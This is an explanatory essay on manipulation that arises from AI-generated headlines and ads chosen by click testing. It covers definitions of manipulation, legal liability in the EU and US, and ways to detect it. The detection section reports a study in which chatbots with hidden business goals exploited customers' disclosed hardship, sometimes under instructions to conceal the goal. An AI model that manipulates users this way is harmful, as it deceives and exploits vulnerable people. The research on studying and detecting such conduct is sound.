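A single round of selection also explains less than evolution does. It explains why the false alarm is on the front page, but not why the language model wrote it. If later headlines copy the winning one, its success also helps explain why they contain false alarms.

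The comparison is weakest on control. People built the headline test, profit from it and can stop it at any time, whereas nobody set up natural selection to produce hoverflies or can stop it. So although the headline's function may be enough to make it manipulative, that doesn't excuse the people running the test.

Rumours are a harder case for the functional view. A rumour can grow more frightening as people pass it on, because they repeat the frightening versions more often. It then seems to meet both conditions, even though no machine or manager is involved. Anyone who finds it absurd to say that the rumour manipulates people has a reason to keep some role for intention.

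### The false alarm on four axes

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. It examines the difficulties of building each into a definition and does not settle on a single one.

A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward in training. Researchers can look for such incentives by drawing a causal diagram and checking whether a path from the system's action to its reward passes through a change in a person. For the tap-water headline, the path runs from the headline to a parent's fear, then to a click and a higher score. The generator and the test together therefore reward false alarms. The language model alone has no such incentive if its weights never change. It may have written the false alarm only because its training data contained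 many similar headlines. Retraining it on the winning headlines would give it the incentive.

A system may have an incentive without acting on it. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They use this definition to distinguish accidents from systematic patterns aimed at an outcome, and make no claim about consciousness or moral status.

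Henry Ashton's definition, which they review, is more exact: a system intends a result of its action if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that the action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The headline software arguably intends clicks in this sense, if its estimated click rates count as foresight. It doesn't intend parents to hold a false belief, because it records clicks and has no information about beliefs.

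Another test for intent is to change how a system's actions affect people and see whether the system adapts. A bandit algorithm might pass, because it would soon favour other headlines if readers stopped clicking on alarming ones. But it would adapt by trial and error, which suggests that the test is too easy to be good evidence of planning. A language model would come much closer to intent if it reasoned that parents click when they fear for their children and wrote the headline on that basis.

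**Covertness** is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Most readers know that headlines compete for their clicks. Few would know that software had picked this one from 1,000, and those who believed its warning didn't know it was invented. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation but can't say which kind of ignorance matters. Klenk denies that covertness is necessary. He describes Zaire, an expert in targeted marketing who starts seeing advertisements for baby products as she nears 30. She knows exactly what the advertisers are doing but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

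On one definition that Carroll and colleagues cite, an action harms a person who would have been better off on balance without it. A parent who buys bottled water for a month because of the headline is worse off than if there had been no headline. A parent who clicks, reads the article and learns that the water is safe has lost perhaps a minute. Whether the headline did harm also depends on what would have replaced it. Without that headline, the site would probably have run the runner-up, which could have been another false alarm.

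Carroll and colleagues see problems both with including intent in the definition of manipulation and with leaving it out. Including it requires a way to measure intent, and researchers don't agree on one. Without intent, the definition may cover accidents, such as a system that tries options at random and once does something covert, harmful and well rewarded. The tap-water headline began as this kind of accident, when the software first showed it to a few hundred readers, but became part of a pattern once the software kept it for its clicks and showed it to everyone.

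### Intent at one remove

An obvious objection is that somebody at the news site did intend to influence readers, and chose clicks as the selection metric for that reason.

Wanting to influence people isn't the same as wanting to mislead them. An honest shopkeeper wants to persuade customers to buy, but not to deceive them. Someone who wants a result also doesn't intend every means that produces it. A manager who pays a bonus for fast deliveries doesn't thereby intend drivers to run red lights, although if they do so repeatedly, it becomes hard for the manager to claim to be surprised.

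An editor who intends only to sell would drop the headline if she learned that it was false, whereas one who intends to manipulate knows that the warning is invented and relies on parents believing it. Parents click because they believe the warning, so their false belief is her means of getting clicks and not a side effect, even if she says that she wanted only the clicks and merely foresaw the belief.

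A reckless editor knows that click tests tend to turn up false alarms and publishes the winners without reading them. This is close to what Baron describes and is probably the most common way for the objection to succeed. An editor who has never thought about the risk isn't reckless in this sense but may still be negligent. The encyclopedia mentions a possible view on which an algorithm is manipulative when and because its designer took too little care to prevent manipulation.

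An editor's actions after learning that the headline is false are good evidence of her intention. If she keeps the headline, she now intends the deception, even if she did not before.

The table shows whether each account would count the false headline as manipulation.

| At the news site | Intention to lead astray | Aim plus recklessness | Indifference to reasons | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
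| An editor invents the warning to get clicks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An editor knowingly keeps the false winner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the falsehood drew the clicks |
| An editor sees only click rates | No | Yes, if she knew the risk | Yes | Yes, if the falsehood drew the clicks |
| Software does everything | No | Only if the people who set it up knew the risk | Yes | Yes, if the falsehood drew the clicks |

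### What depends on the answer

Part of the disagreement may come from asking at once what it is to act manipulatively and what it is to be manipulated. Noggle deliberately built his account on only the first question. Klenk's *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022) separates the two and proposes that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the relevant way. On this view, technology can manipulate people because it can make injustice possible. The parents could then be victims of manipulation even if nobody had acted manipulatively.

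Some philosophers doubt that the label "manipulation" matters much. Anne Barnhill suggests identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether influence of that sort is wrong. For the headline, that feature is a false warning about children's health, and one can object to it without a theory of manipulation. Klenk replies in Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) that there are too many instances of influence to judge one by one, and that a general concept shows what they have in common.

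The choice of definition affects both blame and prevention. Noggle recommended teaching people to examine their own intentions and to feel guilty about manipulating, because outsiders can seldom know what a stranger intends. That can't prevent a false headline that nobody intended. Pepp and colleagues want companies to take precautions before releasing an algorithm, whatever their engineers meant it to do. Tarsney, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than we ordinarily apply to people. Some legal rules require intent, while others depend only on effects.

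The harm to the parents is the same under any of these definitions. They believed a warning that the city never gave, and some of them spent money on bottled water they didn't need. They would have done the same if an editor had made up the headline on purpose.

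## Who is responsible when no one designed the manipulation

The parents who bought bottled water because of a false headline might want somebody to repay them, or at least make sure it doesn't happen again. Several parties helped the headline reach them, though none set out to deceive anyone: the company that trained the language model, the company that supplied the testing tool, the news site, the platform that spread the story, and the readers who clicked.

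### What each party controls, knows and gains

An advertisement such as the one for the sleep supplement passes through a similar chain:

| Party | Controls | Can know | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's training and what it refuses to write | How often it invents claims when asked to persuade | Fees for using the model |
| Tool provider | The prompts, the selection metrics on offer and the reports | Which variants win, across many customers | Fees, or more advertising |
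| Advertiser or creator | The product, the instructions and usually which variants run | Whether a claim about the product is true | Sales or commissions |
| Platform | Ranking, removal and payments to creators | Views, clicks and complaints | Advertising revenue or a share of sales |
| Audience | Its own clicks and purchases | Very little about how the content was made or chosen | Information, entertainment or a product |

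The advertiser can find out that one bad night of sleep does no lasting damage to the brain, but may never see the ad variant that claims it does. The platform has every variant and its click rate, but no special knowledge of sleep. Together the two companies have enough information to catch the false claim, but either one alone may not.

Some companies fill several of these roles. Meta trains models, provides the advertising tools and runs the feeds where the ads appear, so it can't blame a separate developer or tool provider. Some advertisers say Meta's software changed their ads without permission.

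Viewers helped cause the result, but they deserve little blame. A person who clicks on a frightening advertisement doesn't know that the click helps spread it to thousands of others, and one click makes almost no difference. Everyone else in the chain can earn more when a manipulative variant wins, at least until refunds, complaints or fines arrive.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. He reasoned that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. An engineer can do this for a machine with fixed rules, but a machine that changes its rules through experience may act in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such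 machines or accept a gap in responsibility.

Audience selection seems to fit this argument, because a generator's output changes in response to what its audience clicks on, and no engineer can predict which of 500 variants will get the most clicks.

The usual reply is that people can be negligent without foreseeing the particular harm if they could have foreseen harm of that kind. The owner of a dog with a history of biting can't predict whom it will bite next, but is still at fault for letting it run loose. The supplement company can't predict the winning variant either, but it can know that a frightening lie is likely to win a large test if such lies draw the most clicks. If it knows this and still runs the test without checks, it is choosing to take that risk.

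What a company should have foreseen depends on when it acted and what it was selling. In *Deepfake doctors are selling sketchy health products on TikTok*, Little (2023) reported that merchants on TikTok Shop were inventing medical professionals to promote their products. A supplement seller who pays creators based on sales in 2026 therefore has little excuse for not anticipating fake doctors. Similarly, in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) considers problems with chatbots readily foreseeable, because earlier chatbots had failed publicly and Meta spent thousands of hours testing its celebrity chatbots before launching them in 2023.

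Foreseeability is a weaker argument where the evidence is mixed. Words expressing fear lowered clicks at Upworthy, for example, so an editor there had no good reason to expect headline tests to favour frightening stories.

The reply only partly closes the gap. A company that is the first to encounter a new kind of deception may have taken every reasonable precaution. Several parties can also rely on each other, as when the developer expects the advertiser to check facts and the advertiser assumes the tool filters out false claims. Negligence is also usually a lesser wrong than lying, so people who feel lied to may learn only that someone was careless.

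### Laws by the state of mind they require

Laws that could apply to manipulative content differ in what they require the responsible party to have known or intended:

| Rule | State of mind required | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud in common-law countries | Knowing that a claim is false, or being reckless about it | Hard to prove if nobody read the advertisement |
| EU liability protection for hosts | A host can lose protection once it knows of illegal content and fails to act | Gives hosts a reason not to look |
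| US contributory false advertising | Usually knowledge, together with inducing or contributing to the falsehood | Consumers can't sue under the federal law |
| Negligence | None, but the conduct must fall short of reasonable care | Courts often refuse claims for purely financial loss |
| EU ban on manipulative AI | None, although foreseeability matters | Requires significant harm |
| EU unfair commercial practices law | None for misleading claims | Covers only traders dealing with consumers |
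| US FTC Act, deception | None | Only the government can enforce it |

If a law requires proof that a company knew its content was deceptive, a company can reduce its legal risk by not checking. Suppose two companies run the same false advertisement, and only one of them reads its winning variants. If that company misses the lie or hesitates before removing it, its own records may help prove that it knew, while the other company has no such records. Negligence standards and effect standards, which are based on what the content does to people, avoid this problem because a company can't escape liability under them by not looking.

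### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, in force since 2 February 2025 according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, bans some manipulative uses of AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
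2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques have "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of people. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. The changed behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to do so.

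The word "purposefully" in the second condition seems to conflict with "effect" in the third, since it is unclear how an unintended effect could be enough if the technique has to be purposeful. The European Commission resolves this by looking for purpose in the technique, not necessarily in a person's mind. A technique is purposefully manipulative if it is designed to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, or "objectively" aims to. The Commission explicitly says that a system can manipulate people without any human intending it. Its examples include a system that learned to manipulate from its training data and one that learned to game people's ratings.

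The guidelines treat deceptive techniques as a separate category, so a false advertisement need not count as "purposefully manipulative". The Commission says an AI system may learn to deceive simply because deception improves its performance. Retraining on engagement closely matches this description.

The interpretation is less certain for a language model whose weights never change. If a bandit algorithm picks the model's most-clicked advertisement, the operator could argue that the model wrote a false sentence by accident and the audience selected it. The Commission exempts "merely incidental" manipulation, but only if the provider has taken appropriate precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. It is also lenient about ordinary hallucinations, especially when the provider has warned users and added safeguards, but less so in sensitive areas such as health. A false claim in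 one variant may well be incidental, but that is harder to argue if the software has kept the claim for six months because it sells.

Recital 29 of the EU AI Act, part of the explanatory text that helps courts interpret the law, contains another possible defence. It may not be possible to assume that a company intended to distort behaviour when the distortion results from external factors it could not control or reasonably foresee. Although viewers' clicks come from outside the system, a company that uses them to select its advertisements has made them part of the process and can foresee that they will shape the result. The recital also states that a company need not intend significant harm for the prohibition to apply.

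Before the law was final, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) proposed a narrower test. It suggested identifying purposeful manipulation by the incentives, intent and covertness that Carroll and colleagues had described. Its definition of deception also required an intentional act by the AI system, and software that only counts clicks might not be capable of one. The Commission's guidelines also cite Carroll and colleagues, but treat a deceptive effect as enough.

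### How much harm the ban requires

The ban's other conditions will probably exclude most of the advertisements discussed here. "Material distortion" means a substantial loss of people's ability to make an informed decision, and ordinary persuasion doesn't qualify. The European Commission normally considers the effect on an average member of the targeted group, but it allows regulators to consider particular individuals when manipulation is personalised. This could matter for advertisements that reach only poor sleepers.

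Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission lists severity, the number of people affected, their vulnerability, and how long the harm lasts as relevant factors. Harms may accumulate over time, but the Commission also says that the effect on individuals must be material and significant in each case. If a false advertisement persuades a million people to waste €30 each, the total loss is €30 million, yet no buyer may have suffered significant harm. The same advertisement could meet the threshold if it persuaded people to stop taking medicine they need.

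The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that encourages dangerous habits, such as exercising excessively without rest or water. If some users can reasonably be expected to follow the advice and suffer a heart attack, the ban can apply even if the provider didn't intend that outcome. The ban doesn't cover a companion app that uses a humanlike personality to increase engagement if serious harm or unhealthy dependency is unlikely.

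Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission therefore thinks regulators should interpret the ban narrowly, and *Recital 29* says that lawful advertising should not in itself count as harmful manipulation. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) notes that the guidelines are not binding. The EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the ban means, and it could give "purposefully" more weight.

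### Consumer and platform law in the EU

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive fits the supplement advertisement better. It covers misleading practices likely to cause an average consumer to make a purchase or similar decision they would not otherwise have made, and it does not require proof of significant harm. The European Commission notes that even accurate information can count as misleading if its presentation distorts the decision.

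Care is not always a defence either. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), a travel agency's brochure said that some hotels were available only through the agency on certain dates. The hotels had promised exclusivity but broke the promise, so the claim was false even though the agency had tried to make sure it was true. The Court of Justice held that a practice which is misleading under the directive's test is unfair even if the trader took professional care. A supplement company therefore can't excuse a false advertisement by showing that nobody had read it before it ran.

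This directive applies to traders' dealings with consumers. It protects people who buy supplements far more clearly than people who read the tap-water headline, since the news site was not selling them water. The AI Act also covers influence outside commerce, but buying bottled water for a month is unlikely to count as the significant harm it requires.

The Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from their recommender systems, advertising and content moderation. This duty applies whether or not anyone intended harm, so it could cover a ranking system that keeps favouring deceptive videos. But because the duty is to manage risks, a single false advertisement doesn't prove a breach.

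The Digital Services Act also prohibits "dark patterns", interface designs that mislead or pressure users, such as a cancel button that is almost impossible to find. This rule covers the interface, not the words in a post, and it doesn't apply to practices that consumer law already covers. The AI Act leaves the protection for hosts in place, so a platform usually isn't liable for a user's illegal post until it knows about it. The Court of Justice held in *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011) that a marketplace can lose this protection if it takes an active role, for example by optimising how sellers' offers appear. A platform that rewrites advertisements to get more clicks seems to risk losing it too.

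The EU may add to these rules. In October 2024 the Commission concluded that consumer law didn't adequately address deceptive or addictive design and some kinds of personalisation, according to AKD's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action to regulate addictive designs* reports that 72% of respondents to a public consultation wanted binding rules on dark patterns and 70% wanted them on addictive design. Respondents chose to take part, so these figures may not represent the public. Slaughter and May's *Digital Fairness Act* says the Commission aimed to adopt a proposal in late 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on it, so companies will not have to follow any new rules for some time.

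### Deception and platform immunity in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, can act against advertising that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It doesn't have to prove that the advertiser meant to deceive. If the supplement company publishes the false claim about brain damage, the claim is deceptive whether a copywriter chose it or it won a click test.

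The FTC's recent *Amare Complaint* alleges that the supplement company Amare made false health claims both directly and through sellers called "brand partners", who promoted its products on social media. Amare allegedly relied on its own study of ten children, which had no placebo group. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Happy Juice, Unhappy FTC*, the FTC alleges that Amare and its officers knew about the sellers' false claims but took no steps to stop them, such as freezing their commissions. If a court accepts this reasoning, a company that pays people for whatever content sells its products may be responsible for claims it did not write.

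Simpson Thacher's *The Ad Standard* (2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated an FTC order on false advertising because of the administrative process the agency had used. Deceptive advertising is still illegal, but the ruling may force the FTC to bring more cases in court. The agency has proposed rules that would let it seek money from violators, but they cover housing fees and subscriptions, not health claims.

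Platforms have a defence that advertisers lack. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided, so TikTok can normally rely on it when a user uploads a false video. Courts have often applied the same protection to how platforms rank content, but the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) that a platform's own recommendations could fall outside it.

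Section 230 doesn't protect a service from liability for content that it helped to create or develop. On a plain reading, this should include a false claim written by a platform's own advertising tool. The platform could reply that the tool is neutral and only rearranges what the advertiser supplied. The Australian businessman Andrew Forrest sued Meta over scam advertisements that used his likeness, and in 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case under Section 230, partly because the two sides disagreed about whether Meta's tools were neutral or had contributed to the advertisements. How much the tool adds will probably matter, since a tool that invents a medical risk contributes far more to an advertisement than one that crops a photograph.

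Plaintiffs have also avoided Section 230 by suing over the design of a product instead of the posts on it. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of K.G.M., a young woman who said she became addicted to their services as a child. It awarded her $6 million, including punitive damages. That same week, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and set civil penalties of $375 million.

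These verdicts make it easier to argue that a selection metric is part of a product's design, and that a company can be negligent in choosing it. But jury verdicts don't bind other courts, and both cases focused on harm to children. Neither jury had to decide whether selection by clicks had made content more deceptive.

### Humann v. Ambrosia Brands

A dispute over beetroot supplements shows how hard it can be to tell whether manipulative content arose from audience selection or a company's direction. 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory* describes a lawsuit that the supplement company Humann filed in February 2026 against Ambrosia Brands, the company behind the competing brand Rosabella. Humann alleges that Ambrosia directed and influenced the creation of hundreds of TikTok videos and advertisements in which AI-generated "doctors" exaggerated the benefits of Ambrosia's products.

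Creators on TikTok Shop can attach a link to a video and earn a commission when people use it to buy the product. Sales are therefore the selection metric, and creators have good reason to copy whatever sells. One creator, Harry Chang, said on YouTube that he took the script for a Rosabella video from another account and altered it. He then used AI tools to generate two women, one on a stage and one telling viewers to listen to her. The video got 1.3 million views, and Chang said it made him $67,420.

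If Ambrosia provided only commissions, this would be close to pure audience selection, and nobody at the company would need to ask for a fake doctor.

Humann alleges in its complaint that Ambrosia was much more involved, using a private channel on the chat service Discord to coach creators in making AI-generated advertisements. Ambrosia replies that Humann has not presented facts showing that it "induced or materially contributed to the third-party conduct". This argument is about whether Ambrosia is responsible for the videos, and it doesn't change the fact that the doctors in them are not real.

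404 Media found other evidence of close involvement. In a promotional video, Rosabella's founder says that the company paid creators more than $400,000 in a month and that he is a lead coach on the Rosabella server. The company also advertised for an editor to make ten AI videos a day, based on "proven formulas" and following "preset scripts and styles", which suggests that it deliberately reused what had worked. But the advertisement specified "compliant" content and was for a job at the company itself, so it doesn't show that anyone told outside creators to invent doctors. Rosabella had earlier told 404 Media that it did not use AI-generated accounts to promote its products.

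No ruling on these allegations appears to have been reported, but other cases suggest what a court might consider. The online shop Shein sued its competitor Temu over guidelines in which Temu allegedly told influencers to call its products "cheaper" and "way better quality". A judge allowed Shein's claims of direct and contributory false advertising to proceed, according to the legal news service MLex. By contrast, SDNY Blog's *Judge Liman Blogger Shareholder Touting a Company’s Product Was Not Its Agent* describes a ruling that a company isn't liable merely because it communicated with someone who later wrote about its product.

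The allegations against Ambrosia fall somewhere between paying commissions and dictating a message. If coaches supplied false claims, Ambrosia would be much like an ordinary advertiser that hired people to lie. If they posted only a weekly list of the best-selling videos, the case would be harder. A list contains no instructions, but everyone on the channel would understand that the videos were worth copying. A company that knew many of those videos featured fake doctors would be helping to spread them. The Discord messages, and any records of creators who lost commissions for making false claims, could therefore be important evidence.

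Creators can be sued too. In January 2026 the maker of Meowant litter boxes sued a competitor, PetPivot, and several TikTok creators over allegedly deceptive videos, according to KJK's *TikTok Shop’s First Major Review War?* (2026). Citeline's *TikTok’s Affiliate Program Doesn’t Relieve Advertisers Of Responsibility* reports that the US advertising industry's own watchdog has said brands, not platforms, are responsible for making sure affiliates disclose their connection to a product. The law firm Vorys warns that commissions and free products can themselves increase an advertiser's legal risk, so staying ignorant of what its creators do may not protect it.

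### Negligence, strict liability and disclosure

Under a negligence rule, the supplement company would pay for the harm only if it had failed to take reasonable care. One traditional test, from the US case *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), compares the cost of a precaution with the size of the harm it prevents multiplied by the chance of that harm. If checking the winning variant costs $10 of staff time, and a false winner would sell misled customers 500 bottles at $30 each, the check is worth making when the chance of a false winner is more than about one in 1,500. For a company that tests 100 health advertisements at a time, the chance could be hundreds of times higher.

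The calculation is harder when every viewer sees a different version. Checking 8,000 advertisements at ten minutes each would take one person more than 1,300 hours. A court would probably not expect that, but it might expect the company to check a sample and give the generator a list of approved claims. A small advertiser that can't see its variants at all could do neither, so it would make more sense to place the duty on the platform. The European Commission takes a similar approach to the AI Act, expecting each company to take the measures it is best placed to take.

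Strict liability would make the company pay for harm even if it had been careful. This helps when selection itself creates the risk. In the earlier example, testing 100 variants instead of 10 raised the chance of a false winner from 22% to 91%. Under negligence, a company that makes a reasonable check in each test can run as many tests as it likes, and its customers bear the losses from the lies it misses. Strict liability would shift those losses to the company, giving it a reason to run fewer tests or find better checks.

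The EU's new Product Liability Directive extends strict liability for defective products to software sold from 9 December 2026. It covers injury, medically recognised psychological harm and property damage, but not purely financial loss, so someone who wasted €30 on a supplement could not use it to recover the money. Its explanatory text also says that the contents of media files are not products.

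The main objection to stricter liability is that it would discourage harmless testing. Most A/B tests compare things like headlines, colours and photographs, and many make advertisements clearer. The Obama campaign's subject line "I will be outspent" made supporters anxious, but it expressed a real concern. If a campaign had to pay whenever a court later decided that its emails had exploited anxiety, its lawyers might approve only bland ones. Large platforms could afford the legal advice more easily than small advertisers could. Platforms that were liable for every advertisement might also reject lawful ones.

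Concern about discouraging AI has already influenced enforcement. In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of giving customers the means to produce false reviews. The agency set aside its order against the company in December 2025, partly because it thought the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

The objection is much weaker for false factual claims. European consumer law and the FTC Act already apply to misleading advertisements without proof of intent, and companies still run enormous numbers of tests. A company can also check whether a claim is true before publishing it. It is far harder to predict whether a court will think that a truthful advertisement exploited a weakness in people's judgement. This difference is a reason to apply strict liability to false claims and negligence to other kinds of manipulation. Under negligence, a company could defend itself by showing that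 it had looked for likely problems and acted on them.

Disclosure duties would discourage less testing, but they may also achieve less. Viewers who learn from a label that AI made an advertisement still don't know whether the doctor's advice in it is wrong. Krook argues that people can form a close attachment to a chatbot even when they know it is a machine, and cites evidence that AI labels can increase trust in a system.

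Requiring platforms to show advertisers the winning variants and how each performed could help more, because advertisers could then catch false claims and could no longer say they had no way of knowing. At present a platform can make advertisers "solely responsible" for its AI edits, as Meta did in October 2026, without giving them detailed reports. Such a term may settle who pays when Meta and an advertiser disagree, but a misled customer never agreed to it, and it doesn't bind the FTC or a European regulator.

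## How unplanned manipulation can be detected

Investigators of online deception usually look for signs that someone planned it, such as networks of accounts posting the same text, internal emails about misleading customers, or a prompt that tells a language model to frighten people. They would find none of these at the sleep-supplement company. It has one account, its managers discussed only click rates, and the prompt only asked for 500 advertisements. The investigators could clear everyone while the company kept advertising the false claim about brain damage.

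Manipulation can be detected without detecting a plan behind it. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models business goals that customers couldn't see, such as promoting a $150 airline voucher over a $420 refund. When a customer mentioned that money was extremely tight, one model used this as a reason to take the voucher. The researchers then trained programs to judge from the conversation whether the chatbot had exploited what the customer disclosed and whether a hidden goal lay behind its advice. On a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect, the programs scored about 90% on exploitation, even when the chatbot was instructed to hide its goal, but only 53% to 61% on whether there was a hidden goal.

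Training on examples of hidden goals raised the lower figure to 84%. With audience selection, however, there may be no hidden goal, in which case even a perfect detector of bad intentions would find nothing. Detection therefore has to start from the content and what happened to it.

### What labels and watermarks show

AI labelling systems examine content, but they check whether AI made it, not whether it is true. All 500 sleep advertisements are AI-made, so a perfect labelling system would give the 12 false ones the same label as the other 488. It would not label the same false claim if a copywriter had written it.

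Platforms base their labels on creators' own declarations, metadata that AI tools attach to files, and watermarks hidden in the content itself. In July 2026 Google announced that it would use its SynthID watermark to detect and label AI content in advertisements (Hutchinson, 2026, *Google adds AI creation disclosure for ads*). Facebook's labelling rules for posts focus on realistic pictures and sound, so a false sentence beside a genuine photograph needs no AI label.

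Labels are unreliable even as a guide to what is AI-made. Rijo (2026), in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*, reports that Resemble AI, a company that sells detection software, scanned 37,768 pictures and videos from Facebook and Instagram advertisements in September 2026. Its software flagged 3,379 as AI-generated or altered, and the advertisement's text mentioned AI for only two of those.

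This is a poor measure of compliance. Meta shows its own AI tags separately from the advertiser's text (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds updated disclosure tags for AI-generated ads*), so an advertisement could carry a tag and still count as undisclosed. The flags also depend on Resemble's own detector. If it wrongly flags 2% of genuine files, about 700 of the 3,379 flags would be false alarms. Not every AI picture requires disclosure, either. New York's law, for example, covers synthetic performers, and only 46% of the fakes that Resemble categorised showed a person. None of the 971 files checked for provenance metadata (a record of a file's origin) had any, but uploading may have removed it.

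Independent audits have found much higher labelling rates, though for ordinary posts. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted AI content it had made itself, so it didn't need a detector. In October 2025 the platforms correctly labelled 169 of its 516 posts, or about a third. When Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 pictures and videos, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105. AI Forensics, which published Stanusch and colleagues' study of hashtags, found labels on about half of the AI imagery on TikTok and 23% on Instagram, though the Instagram figure comes from only 13 posts.

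Some of the failures are technical. According to IPTC, a standards body for news media, Instagram recognised some pictures from Meta's AI tool that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. No comparable audit of Meta's advertising tags appears to exist, so nobody outside the company knows what share of AI advertisements are tagged.

Selection can discourage labels in advertising as it can in feeds. Rijo (2026) reports in *AI ad labels cut click-through 31.5%, IAB framework cites NYU study* that labels reduced clicks on advertisements by almost a third. Facebook has begun to encourage labels on posts by limiting the reach of realistic AI content that it detects and the creator has not labelled. Hutchinson (2026) reported these rules on 2 December in *Facebook expands AI disclosures*.

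### Judging items one at a time

The most direct method is to have people read the content and mark what is manipulative, but this is difficult to do consistently. In a study by Jiang, Li and colleagues, two annotators labelled 300 chatbot replies. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.90 on whether a reply pushed the customer towards an option, but 0.69 on whether it exploited the customer's situation. Such disagreement limits how reliable software trained on these judgements can be.

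The same study tested how well software detects exploitative replies. Every reply in the test pushed an option, and half were exploitative, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Small language models trained for the task were right 79% of the time from the reply alone, and 83% when they could also read the customer's message. General-purpose models given no examples did much worse. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.6-Flash were right 62% of the time, and smaller ones barely beat guessing.

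The customer's message matters because the same words can exploit one person and be harmless to another. The researchers swapped the customer's statement for its opposite and collected 4,226 replies for which this changed the correct answer. On these, a program that saw only the reply did no better than chance, while one that also read the customer's message was right 96% of the time. Similarly, an auditor of the sleep advertisements would want to know whether they went to people who sleep badly.

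The programs also made more mistakes on replies to vulnerable customers, where mistakes matter most. They missed between 14% and 30% of exploitative replies to these customers, compared with 3% to 16% for customers who had indicated they were not vulnerable, for example by saying that money was no problem. This may be because a sentence that comforts a worried customer shares many words with one that uses the worry to sell something. The programs were also less accurate on kinds of vulnerability that were absent from their training data. This is a particular weakness against audience selection, which can produce appeals that nobody thought to include in that data.

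*Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) tested language models as judges of ten kinds of manipulation, including false claims of expertise, invented consensus and emotional pressure. Half of the test items contained one of the ten. The judges received either a description of the tactic to look for or only a general instruction to look for manipulation.

| Judge | False alarms, tactic described | Misses, tactic described | False alarms, general instruction | Misses, general instruction |
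|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 12% | 19% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 18% | 10% | 27% |
| o3 | 10% | 22% | 3% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15% | 7% | 66% | 2% |

The general instruction is closer to the real task, because an auditor rarely knows in advance which manipulative technique an audience has rewarded. Neither study tested the strongest models available in late 2026, which may do better. But the manipulation in this test was deliberately obvious, so subtler material would probably be harder to detect.

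False alarms become a serious problem when manipulation is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 variants are manipulative and the judge performs as well as GPT-4.1 did with the tactic described. It catches about 18 of the 20, but it also flags 98 of the 980 honest variants. Only 15% of its flags are then correct. In general,

share of flags that are correct = TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

where π is the true rate of manipulation, TPR is the share of manipulative items that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of honest items it wrongly flags. Such a judge can still save work, because a person need read only 116 variants instead of 1,000. It shouldn't decide by itself which ones to remove.

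### Comparing variants with views

To show that audience selection favoured manipulative advertisements, an auditor needs to score every variant, including the failures, rather than just list the manipulative ones. The auditor then needs to compare the item rate (the share of variants that are manipulative) with the reach-weighted rate (the share of views that go to manipulative variants).

Suppose the 1,000 variants get a million views in total. The 20 manipulative variants are 2% of the variants but get 120,000 views, a reach-weighted rate of 12%. Viewers therefore see manipulation six times as often as they would if every variant got an equal share of views. If the two rates were equal, selection would have made no difference, and if the reach-weighted rate were lower, selection would have reduced viewers' exposure to manipulation.

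If a variant's number of descendants is proportional to its views, the gap between the two rates, here 10 percentage points, is also the selection term in the Price equation. If the next batch starts out with an item rate above 2%, it has inherited some of that advantage.

The sixfold figure doesn't by itself show that people preferred the manipulative variants. One of them may have collected 100,000 of the 120,000 views through luck, so an auditor should estimate the uncertainty by resampling variants rather than views. The advertiser may also have spent more on those variants, or the delivery software may have shown them to people who click a lot.

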